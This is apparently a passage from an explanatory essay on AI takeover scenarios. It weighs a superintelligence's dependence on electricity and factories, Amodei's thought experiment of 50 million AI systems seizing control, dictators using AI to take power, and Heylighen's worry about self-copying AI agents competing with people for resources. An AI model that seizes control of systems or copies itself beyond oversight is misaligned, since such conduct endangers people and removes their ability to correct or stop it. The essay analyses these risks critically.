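Success against computer networks is weak evidence about the danger in biology. An AI attacking a network can try hundreds of ideas and learn from the results in 15 hours, while a biologist may still be waiting for a first result. Biological work also requires someone to obtain materials and handle them correctly. AI could help people with both, so the danger in biology may be growing too, but nobody can estimate it from the Zero Energy results.

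A superintelligence would also find it hard to operate without people, because its computers would need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If it disabled a country's power stations, the computers it ran on there would soon lose power. Amodei suggests that it could take control of existing robots and speed up the design of new ones. But it would need mines and factories to build them in large numbers, and people would probably notice.

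An AI that took over a government's computers might also still be unable to govern, because officials who received strange orders could telephone each other and soldiers could refuse to obey. Amodei imagines 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. This is his judgement of a thought experiment, and nobody has come close to testing it. He also considers a dictator or a company using an AI it controls to seize power, which would remove many of these obstacles. A dictator already has soldiers, factories and officials, so the AI would only have to make them more effective.

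Heylighen dismisses the paperclip story but worries about AI agents that could copy themselves. If the copies varied, the ones that spread most successfully would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to anyone, and they could come to compete with people for electricity. Such agents would not need a master plan or a list of obstacles to do harm, just as biological viruses have killed many millions of people without any intelligence.
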